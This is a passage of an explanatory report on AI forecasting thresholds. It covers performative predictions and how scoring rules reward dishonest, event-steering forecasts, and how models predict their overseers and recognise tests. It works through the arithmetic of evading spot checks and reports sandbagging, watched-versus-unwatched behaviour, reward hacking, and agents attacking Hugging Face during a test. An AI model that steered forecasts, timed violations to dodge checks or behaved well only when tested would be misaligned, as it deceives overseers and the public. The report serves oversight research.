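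A better test would use a game or simulated company that testers can save and reload. The agent would receive a goal and a list of possible first actions, and it would state its chance of success after each. The testers would make the agent start with each action many times and let it continue from there. They have to try every action, because otherwise they would learn nothing about those the agent rejected. They would then compare how often the agent's preferred action led to success with the rates for the best and the average action. The agent might still distort the results by trying harder after its preferred action, so that its forecast came true.

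The test should also measure how much the forecasts help, just as biological tests compare novices with and without a model. Testers could pass the forecasts to a simple program that always takes the highest-rated option, then compare its results with those from choosing at random. If the program succeeds 40% of the time at random and 50% of the time with the forecasts, the gain is ten percentage points. Testing the same agent with and without its forecasts would be less informative, because a capable model can weigh its options without writing anything down. The comparison with random choice also applies when a person uses the model to rank actions.

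To measure how far ahead the forecasts help, testers could repeat the exercise with goals that take 10, 50 and 200 turns and see when the gain disappears. An agent whose forecasts help for only ten turns may be able to win a battle but not to build up the power to win a war. Turns don't translate into months of real politics, though, and testers can't learn from a game how well an agent would predict human beings.

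Lee and colleagues suggest using social simulations in which AI models play people under pressure. The simulated people would be more varied than Freeciv's rule-based opponents, but an AI agent may find other AI models easier to predict than real people. Testers could get better evidence from harmless experiments with real volunteers. For example, an agent could forecast how many people would reply to each of ten versions of an invitation, and the testers could then send the versions at random. The results would arrive within days but cover only small decisions and short horizons.

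The threshold would have to depend on what the agent can do without anyone's approval as well as on how well it forecasts, so even a reliable test wouldn't determine where to set it. A ten-point gain in choosing invitations is harmless, but the same gain could matter a great deal for an agent that controls a bank account and negotiates with officials.

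## Forecasts that change the events they predict

In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster can publish a correct election forecast if voters react to it. A candidate who leads in the forecast may gain votes because some people like to back a winner (a bandwagon effect), or lose votes because others feel sorry for the loser (an underdog effect). Either way, publishing the forecast changes the result. An AI system's answers can also change events when people act on them, so a system that can't send an email or spend money may still affect an election, a bank or a war.

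A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if it makes the event less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and charges him a higher interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. Traffic forecasts can defeat themselves, because drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it.

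### The forecast that comes true

*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people's reactions to forecasts made correct economic forecasts impossible. Simon showed that correct forecasts can still be possible when people react to them. Suppose a private poll gives a candidate 52% of the vote. If the pollster publishes 52%, the bandwagon effect raises her share to 54%. If he publishes 54%, she gets 55%. But if he publishes 56%, she gets 56%, and the forecast is correct. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point.

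Simon proved that at least one fixed point exists if the result varies without jumps as the published forecast changes. The result can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal for some forecast in that range.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) published a similar proof about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. It shows that if someone can predict an event correctly in private, a correct public prediction also exists. It doesn't show that anyone can make the private prediction. Grunberg and Modigliani explain this limit in a passage that Rochberg (1967) reproduces in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*.

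Reactions to a forecast can also change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a government sends troops to its border whenever the published chance of an invasion is 50% or more, and the invader attacks only if the troops stay at home. A forecast below 50% then leads to an invasion and one of 50% or more prevents it, so no single number is right. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still pass demanding tests of calibration by choosing her forecasts partly at random. Here she could switch randomly between 49% and 51%, and invasions would follow about half the time. But her forecasts would hardly vary, so they would explain almost none of the variation in whether invasions happen. Perdomo warns that calibrated forecasts can be this uninformative even when better ones are available.

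### Why a false announcement can score best

Even when a correct public forecast exists, a forecaster may do better by announcing something else. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes an event happen with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only correct announcement is p = 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

Putting q = 0.3 + 0.5p into the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), gives 0.3 − 0.1p:

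| Announcement | Chance that the event then happens | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The Brier score normally rewards honesty because the true chance of an event stays the same whatever the forecaster says. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which states it explicitly. When a forecast does affect the event, a forecaster can get the best score by announcing that the event is certain, even if it still fails to happen one time in five. Her announcement makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict, which improves her score more than the exaggeration worsens it.

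A forecaster can get a good score by predicting the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving the world towards something easier to predict, which they call steering. If the forecaster switched from 60% to 100% and the event's chance stayed at 60%, her score would worsen from 0.24 to 0.40. But the switch also raises the chance to 80%, which improves her score by 0.20, more than the 0.16 she loses by exaggerating.

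Perdomo and colleagues call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative, and they define two kinds of success:

- A model is **performatively stable** if it has the best score in the world that its own predictions create, so its developer sees no reason to change it. In the example, this is the announcement of 60%.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the best score after taking into account that different predictions create different worlds. In the example, this is the announcement of 100%.

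Perdomo and colleagues' main result is a proof that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest outcomes settles at a stable point if the world's reaction to the forecasts is weak enough compared with how sharply the score penalizes errors. For a single probability and the Brier score, raising the forecast by one percentage point must change the event's chance by less than one point. For example, a forecaster who first announces 30% might see the event happen 45% of the time. She then announces 45% and sees 52.5%, and her forecasts get closer to 60% with each round.

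### Other scores and other questions

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a different scoring rule would solve the problem. They were interested in oracle AIs, proposed systems that make predictions but don't pursue goals in the world. They called a prediction honest if it matched what the forecaster believed would happen once she had made it. For every scoring rule that would normally reward only honesty, they found cases in which an honest prediction exists but a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring prediction is almost never exactly honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

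The size of the distortion depends on the forecaster's influence, which is how many points the event's chance moves when the announcement moves by one point. With the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring announcement and the event's true chance is at most the influence multiplied by the announcement's distance from 50%. An influence of 0.5 therefore allows a gap of up to 25 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run has a more serious problem. A newspaper's AI announces the chance of a run, and readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula the researchers chose, announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same Brier score, 0.09 (lower is better), so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank. If the AI could also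 be dishonest and cared only about its score, it would announce that a run is certain. This would make a run about 95% likely and score 0.054, while the best reassuring announcement would score 0.078.

Advice can go wrong in a similar way, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. In their example, a client will follow whichever of two plans has the better forecast, and the adviser is scored only on the forecast for that plan. Plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 5% chance. An honest adviser recommends plan A and expects a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). A dishonest adviser says that plan A has no chance, so the client follows plan B and the false forecast is never tested. That adviser expects a score of about 0.05 for correctly predicting that plan B would probably fail.

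An AI system trained only on past events can't score better by steering events, because its answers can't change what has already happened. The incentive to steer appears when developers train a system on the outcomes of forecasts that people read, or keep whichever published forecaster has the best record. The system doesn't have to intend harm or know that people read its forecasts, because developers will keep the versions that exaggerate if those score better.

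### Removing the incentive

Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, a special scoring rule can make the forecast with the best expected score as close to honest as desired. But the penalty for the same small error must be far larger at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be this close to honest.

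Their other remedy is to adjust the forecast to the latest outcomes without rewarding the system for influencing them, as the retraining in the earlier example does. This leads to honest forecasts, but the starting point determines which one the system reaches. In the bank example, an AI that first announces 40% will drift down to 10%, while one that first announces 70% will drift up to 90%, and the bank will probably fail.

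*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, a computer hides the answer from everyone and scores it automatically once the outcome is known. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no score. Because the oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, it cannot raise its score by influencing readers.

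The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Suppose the event in the earlier example would happen 45% of the time without an announcement. If the oracle predicts 45% and people read this, the event happens 52.5% of the time. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar error when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earned 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. More training didn't remove the error, because the oracle was never trained on answers that people had read.

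The oracle also learns slowly, because only forecasts with hidden answers are scored. If the computer hides one answer in a hundred, 1,764 scored forecasts require 176,400 questions. Users can't ask a second oracle the questions whose answers were hidden, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

For warnings, though, the oracle's mistake is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A government that asks about a famine mostly wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, which is close to what this oracle predicts.

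Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. That would make it harder for the oracle to talk its way out of human control, but even a single percentage can start a bank run. Conditional forecasts may be more practical when a forecast affects the outcome through one known decision. A bank could ask for a borrower's chance of default at each interest rate, and its choice of rate would not make those forecasts wrong. This is much harder for elections, where a forecast can affect voters, donors and journalists at once.

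### Measured effects on votes and prices

The evidence that forecasts change turnout is mixed. In *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), 1,171 people played a voting game. Voting cost $1, and each player won or lost $2 depending on their team's result. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the forecast chance of winning moved 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 when it moved 40 points. Changes in the predicted share of the vote had no detectable effect.

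Those drops would be large enough to change the result of a close election, but only if one side lost more voters than the other. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that leading and trailing teams reacted differently. Their case for a real effect in 2016 rests partly on evidence that Democrats, whose candidate was ahead, saw more of these forecasts.

Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the study showed people to be underconfident in such forecasts. People who saw an 87% chance of winning did underestimate it, putting it at 70% on average. But they also expected a landslide, with the candidate winning about 65% of the vote when the equivalent prediction was 55%. Another critic, Oleg Urminsky, had found no significant effect on voting intentions in a survey of 198 people. The blog post *so what about that claim that probabilistic election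 forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) replies that such a small survey is weak evidence, and leaves open whether these forecasts can swing an election. Urminsky answered that four of his studies combined, with 854 people, also showed no significant effect, but he accepted that an effect might still exist among millions of voters.

Evidence from real elections is also mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. However, voters can be almost certain who has won after seeing exit polls, which is usually not true of a forecast. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) showed American voters different polls before the 2010 elections for governor in *One in a Million*. Westwood and colleagues list this experiment among those that found no effect on turnout. Forecasts may also change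 how people vote. In a survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found a bandwagon effect but no underdog effect.

Market prices can react to a forecast within minutes. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight misread partial results, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. Their odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and interest rates on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The forecast is a likely cause because little else was happening at the time, though some traders may have independently misread the same results.

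None of this evidence suggests that election forecasts have an influence anywhere near 0.5. Bank runs may be more sensitive, because a depositor who expects others to withdraw their money has good reason to withdraw his own.

### Audience and accuracy

When forecasts can't affect the outcomes, a benchmark score doesn't measure whether a model would use its forecasts to steer events. A country's inflation rate, for example, won't change because a model predicted it on ForecastBench. A model that is honest with everyone can therefore get the same score as one that would exaggerate to a large audience, and both would fall on the same side of an accuracy threshold.

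Scores on published forecasts can also mislead a regulator by making steering look like skill. In the worked example, steering improves the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20, a change twice the size of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment that produced this kind of improvement. An AI repeatedly predicted whether each of 201 people would take one box or two. When it always predicted two, people changed their behaviour and its accuracy rose significantly, although the AI had learned nothing. When it always predicted one, its accuracy stayed about the same.

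Influence depends heavily on how many people see a forecast. The next table assumes that influence is 0.5 when everyone reads the forecast and falls in proportion as fewer people do, with 60% always the honest announcement:

| Share of the public reading it | Best-scoring announcement | Chance that the event then happens | Gain in Brier score from dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
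| 40% | 63% | 61% | 0.0007 |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 0.008 |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 0.04 |

The forecaster is equally skilled in every row. With a small audience, the reward for exaggerating is so slight that training would hardly reinforce the habit, but the reward grows very quickly as the audience approaches the whole public. Skill still matters indirectly, because people are more likely to trust a forecaster with a good record. But a mediocre forecaster built into every depositor's banking app could do more to cause a bank run than an excellent one that a hedge fund keeps secret.

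Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term performative power for a platform's ability to steer people through its predictions. A company could estimate it by withholding some forecasts at random and comparing what happens with and without them. This would work for loans or traffic, where there are thousands of similar cases, but not for a war or a national election. For those, a regulator could still limit when and how widely a forecast spreads, as some countries do with opinion polls just before a vote.

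## Predicting the people who oversee and test an AI system

Overseer prediction means forecasting what the people or programs that check an AI system will notice, conclude or do. An AI system could gain a lot from this, even though only a few people check its work. A model could be good at predicting its overseers but mediocre at forecasting elections and oil prices, and no public forecasting benchmark would show that skill.

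### Prediction and evasion

Suppose an AI agent keeps a company's accounts, and an auditor reviews some of its entries every Friday. If the agent understands people in general, it expects auditors to look harder at large payments than small ones. If it can also predict this particular auditor, it may expect her to question travel costs but skip software invoices. The agent does nothing wrong by predicting this, and becomes evasive only if it acts on the prediction to avoid correction, for example by making an improper payment because it expects her to miss it.

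Evasion also requires a motive and an opportunity. The motive could be any goal that correction would block, such as getting credit for a task the agent hasn't completed. The opportunity is some control over what the auditor sees or when the agent acts. An agent that only suggests payments for a clerk to check and make has less opportunity than one with access to the bank account. The agent also has to forecast the effects of its own actions, such as how the auditor would react to an entry it is considering.

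The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists these elements separately. Self-reasoning and evading human oversight come directly after forecasting in its list of capabilities. Self-reasoning covers a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, including the ability to recognise a test. The Code lists motives, such as goals that conflict with human intentions, among a model's propensities. It lists opportunities, such as weak human oversight, among the conditions in which a model operates.

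The Code does not list the ability to predict overseers separately, but a company would find it harder to dismiss than general forecasting ability. The Code names self-reasoning and deception as possible causes of loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory must analyse. It also requires testers to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for instance by underperforming on purpose.

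### Why this skill suits a threshold better

Unlike general forecasting, a model's ability to predict its own overseers has few everyday uses. Hardly any customer needs a model that can predict which of its mistakes its developer's safety team will overlook. But people have good reasons to predict how other reviewers will behave. Job applicants study interviewers, and lawyers study judges, although France bans some profiling of judges. A threshold therefore has to cover only predictions about a model's own overseers. Otherwise it will have the same dual-use problem as a threshold on accuracy.

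Many safeguards also work only if the model can't fully predict its overseers. Suppose a company checks 5% of an agent's actions, and a check always detects any rule violation. If the agent breaks the rules 20 times without knowing when the checks will come, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent can choose moments when the chance of a check is only 1%, that falls to about 18%, even though the company still checks 5% of all actions.

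Suppose a company wants at least a 50% chance of catching an agent that breaks the rules 20 times. The chance of a check must then stay above about 3.4%, even at the moments the agent would choose for breaking them. Tests could show whether the agent predicts checks well enough to find moments when the chance is lower. This calculation gives a regulator a reason to set a limit on forecasting ability at a particular level, which a Brier score on world events doesn't.

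The company could also respond by changing the oversight instead of the model. If a computer schedules each check at random at the last moment, even a perfect forecaster can't know when it will come. People are harder to make unpredictable, because reviewers have habits and blind spots, and test designers tend to reuse formats that worked before. A model might therefore be above the threshold with one team of reviewers and below it with another, even though its general forecasting ability is the same.

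### The objection from helpfulness

Models learn to be helpful partly by learning what reviewers will reject. In a common training method, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones, so the model learns, at least implicitly, to predict ratings. A programming assistant that predicts a complaint about a missing safety check can add the check before anyone asks. If developers trained this ability away, the assistant would be less useful and probably less safe, because it might delete a folder without realising that the user would object.

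As with own-action forecasting, a threshold could trigger added safeguards without requiring developers to remove the ability, but nearly every good assistant would cross a threshold that covered every kind of prediction about reviewers. A better reply is to distinguish what a reviewer would reject if she knew all the facts from what she will actually notice. To be helpful, a model mostly needs to predict what she would reject, whereas to evade her it must also find the things she would reject but won't notice. Testers could measure that second ability separately. A helpful model also doesn't need information about when an inspection is due or how a hidden test is scored, so a developer can withhold it with little effect on users. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, lists limiting what models learn about evaluations during training as one countermeasure.

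This reply has a weakness, because when a rater misses an error and rates the answer highly, training rewards the error too. A model may therefore learn people's standards and their blind spots from the same ratings, and it may be impossible to remove one without damaging the other. Predicting oversights also has a legitimate use, since an assistant could warn a tired reviewer about the line she is most likely to misread. So the objection is a good reason not to ban overseer prediction, but it doesn't rule out extra safeguards for models that are unusually good at predicting what their reviewers will miss.

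### Scoring against the base rate

Testers can measure how well a model predicts its overseers much faster than they can measure geopolitical forecasting, because reviewers usually give their verdicts within hours or days. The main mistake to avoid is ignoring the base rate. If a reviewer flags 10% of a model's outputs, a forecaster who always guesses "not flagged" is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about her. A constant forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, and a model shows skill only if its score is lower.

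Suppose a model forecasts whether a reviewer will flag each of 1,000 outputs. It gives 100 of them a 60% chance of being flagged and the other 900 a 4.4% chance. The reviewer flags 60 of the first group and 40 of the second, so the model is well calibrated.

| Forecaster | Correct yes-or-no guesses | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 90% | 0.100 | −11% |
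| Always says 10% | 90% | 0.090 | 0% |
| The model | 92% | 0.062 | 31% |

Judged by its share of correct guesses, the model looks barely better than someone who knows nothing. But if it held back the 100 riskier outputs, the share of its work that the reviewer flagged would fall from 10% to 4.4%. The reviewer would see the same fall if the model had instead corrected the faults in those outputs, so the reviewer can't tell from a low flag rate whether a model is careful or evasive.

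A second test could show whether a model can predict a particular reviewer or only people in general. Testers could collect 200 outputs that only one of two reviewers had flagged, 100 flagged by each, and ask the model who had flagged each one. A model that could predict only how reviewers usually behave would be right about half the time and would rarely score above 57% by chance.

Testers could measure whether a model can predict what reviewers miss by planting known faults in documents and asking the model which ones the reviewers will overlook. They should use stand-in reviewers and keep the results out of the model's training data, so that the model doesn't learn the skill from the test.

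A model that is very good at predicting its testers might foresee the consequences of a high score and do badly on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, a misaligned model might underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A low score on overseer prediction is therefore less reassuring than a low score on a skill that wouldn't help a model hide its abilities.

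### How well models predict people

There is good evidence that language models can predict human behaviour in experiments. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' existing models did. Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 forecast the results of 70 survey experiments with American participants. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, and GPT-4 did about as well on studies whose results weren't public when its training data ended.

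Hewitt and colleagues' result is about the average response of large groups, so it is weak evidence about whether a model can predict how one reviewer will respond on a given day. Centaur comes closer, because it predicts a person's next choice in an experiment from their earlier ones. But most of the experiments were simple tasks with a few options, while a safety reviewer may read a long record of an agent's work and object to almost anything in it. Neither project tested whether a model can predict its own overseers.

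### How well models recognise tests

Researchers have studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, much more closely than other parts of overseer prediction. From this recognition alone, a model can predict that somebody will probably examine what it does, but not what they are looking for.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that evaluation awareness became a practical difficulty for testers only in 2025.

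In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well AI models recognize tests. They showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked whether each was a test. Because different models respond best to different wordings, the researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three large companies in the study, the newest model scored highest.

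A model can't improve its score on this measure by calling everything a test. But the measure reflects discrimination, not calibration, so a model that was far too suspicious could still score well. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic, and the models may not have answered honestly. Li and colleagues also found that the ratings depended partly on which model had written the transcript, and they could only partly correct for this.

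A deceptive model that scored 0.89 would still be very uncertain about whether it was being tested. If its ratings follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, it could recognise about 80% of tests while mistaking about 20% of real tasks for tests. Suppose 100 of its next 10,000 tasks are tests. It would recognise 80 of them but also suspect 1,980 real tasks, so only about 4% of the tasks it suspected would be tests. If it behaved well only when it suspected a test, it would still behave badly in the other 20 tests, where its developers could see it, though those tests might not include the situations in which bad behaviour would do the most harm.

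Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. The reports that companies publish with new models, known as system cards, include several signs of this:

- Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did.
- For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading as significant, and said that the model didn't always put them into words.
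- OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than for GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

People who read only a model's written reasoning can miss much of this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that 6.5% of the model's turns showed signs of awareness only in its internal activity, while the model put its awareness into words in about 1.1%.

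Anthropic's most recent figures also cover whether a model's awareness of being tested affected its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript from a behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair because 43% would be alarming if the model was hiding bad behaviour, but much less so if it was only writing tidier answers.

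### What models do when they recognise a test

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes an earlier study of 25 models, in which compliance differed by more than 1% between observed and unobserved conditions in only five. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports that a team at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar in India found much larger effects in ten other models. When told that someone might monitor their answers, these models followed rules more often, by 5 to 50 percentage points on average. Most of the ten were small or old by 2026 standards.

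A tentative test of newer models suggests that the effect may be growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut 7% of the time, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work and, because such tests are expensive, tried only one added line, in a task designed to tempt models into cheating.

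Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. The test measured whether an agent heeded warnings it came across during a task. All six heeded them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

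The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain why. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the right purpose substantially improved their results, and telling them a wrong one made their results worse. The tests were only approximately matched to real work, but the experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled what the models were told.

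*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its ability than when it treated it as a test of its limits. A threshold based only on whether a model recognises tests would therefore miss the more important half of the skill, which is identifying what a test is for. Testers also need to ask the model what the test is for and score its answer against the real purpose.

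OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that more capable models notice inconsistencies in simulated tools and artificial data, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may be recognisable as a test to the next. Models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations. However, OpenAI found that the models that did better in its warnings test tended to do better in real work, so a test that models recognise can still be useful for comparing them.

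### Motive without accurate prediction

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that AI agents can do harm by acting on poor predictions about their overseers. OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, concludes that they seemed to do so mainly to understand the program that scored the test. The agents wrongly believed that this program would check how they had reached their answers.

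They had a strong motive and plenty of opportunity, but they predicted the scorer poorly. If they had predicted it correctly, they might have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, although cheating on the test would have been easier. A high score on overseer prediction is therefore a reason to add safeguards, but a low score isn't a reason to relax them.

Motive is hard to measure when models recognise tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploited flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Astra may be less inclined to cheat, or it may have recognised the scenarios and behaved better than it otherwise would, since it shows more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Testers could learn more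 by giving a model a real task with a hidden score and recording how much effort it puts into finding out how the scoring works when the task doesn't require it.

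## Thresholds tied to specific routes to harm

A threshold on how well a model predicts its overseers guards against AI systems that evade human control, but it doesn't address people who use an obedient model to harm others. For misuse, a regulator could base the threshold on how much a model's forecasts contribute to a particular harm, rather than on their general accuracy. A mediocre forecaster that gave blackmailers a large advantage would then need special safeguards, but a model that scored well on ForecastBench without helping anyone rig an election or start a war would not.

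### From an actor to a safeguard

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer a general way to judge how likely people are to misuse an AI system for a given purpose. Testers check whether the system can serve the purpose at all, then how well it does so compared with other tools, and finally whether anyone actually uses it that way. Forecasting needs some extra work, because someone who acts on a forecast usually needs other things as well. A version of the method for forecasting could go like this:

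1. Name the actor and the harm, such as a small party that wants to keep its rivals' supporters from voting.
2. List everything the plan needs, including money, staff, reach, force, access to the victims and predictions.
3. Check whether prediction is the scarce input, meaning that the actor already has the rest or can easily get it.
4. Measure the forecaster's uplift over the tools the actor would otherwise use.
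5. Decide before the test how much uplift will trigger safeguards.
6. Choose a safeguard that makes this route harder, such as identity checks on customers who buy forecasts in bulk.

Identifying the scarce input matters because the same forecaster can help one actor much more than another. Suppose a plot needs money, followers and good predictions, and fails if any of them is missing. A fringe group has a 10% chance of raising the money, a 20% chance of finding the followers and a 50% chance of predicting well enough. If these chances are independent, the plot has a 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1% chance of success. A forecaster that raises the group's chance of predicting well enough to 90% raises its chance of success to only 1.8%. If a faction has the same 50% chance of predicting well enough but a 90% chance each of getting the money and the followers, the forecaster raises its chance of success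 from about 41% to 73%.

The comparison with other tools is easy to forget. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and the exercise drew a lot of attention from policymakers. But as Goldstein and Sastry point out, nobody had checked whether the chatbot was more useful than Google.

### Choosing messages for voters

A campaign that wants to mislead voters needs messages, money, a way to reach people and some idea of how different groups will respond. Good predictions of those responses seem to be scarce. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), campaign professionals were no better than ordinary people at predicting the effects of 172 messages. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance.

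AI might do better. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, since published in Nature, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4 forecast the results of 70 survey experiments about as accurately as the combined forecasts of many people. Its predictions correlated less well with the results of 15 much larger studies, though experts' pooled forecasts did no better. GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. That error would matter little to a campaign, which only has to know which message works best.

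The researchers also tested whether models could be misused to pick out social media posts likely to make people less willing to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts might still rank existing ones, and he wants safeguards to cover ranking and targeting.

Targeting is probably harder for AI than ranking. *The AI interviewer* describes a test in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. A campaign needs to predict interactions to know which message will work on which group. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the results of 276 real-world experiments with 78% accuracy, but found that results could be much harder to predict when the experiments were about ethnicity,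 social norms and ethical dilemmas, subjects that dishonest campaigns often exploit.

Even a scarce prediction may not be worth much. If a campaign chooses the message with the best forecast, its average gain over choosing at random is roughly

r × s × m

where r is the correlation between the forecasts and the messages' true effects, s is the standard deviation of those effects, and m depends on how many messages there are. (For 50 messages whose effects follow a bell curve, m is about 2.25.) With a correlation of 0.4 and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the gain is 0.9 points among the people who see the message. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, the gain is 0.18 points, and the campaign would do better to spend its money on reaching more people.

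So reach is probably a more common limit than prediction. Prediction could be the main limit for a rich campaign in a very close election, which can already reach nearly everyone it wants to. But such a campaign can also test its messages on a few thousand volunteers, so an AI forecaster helps only by what it adds to those tests.

### What the persuasion trials leave out

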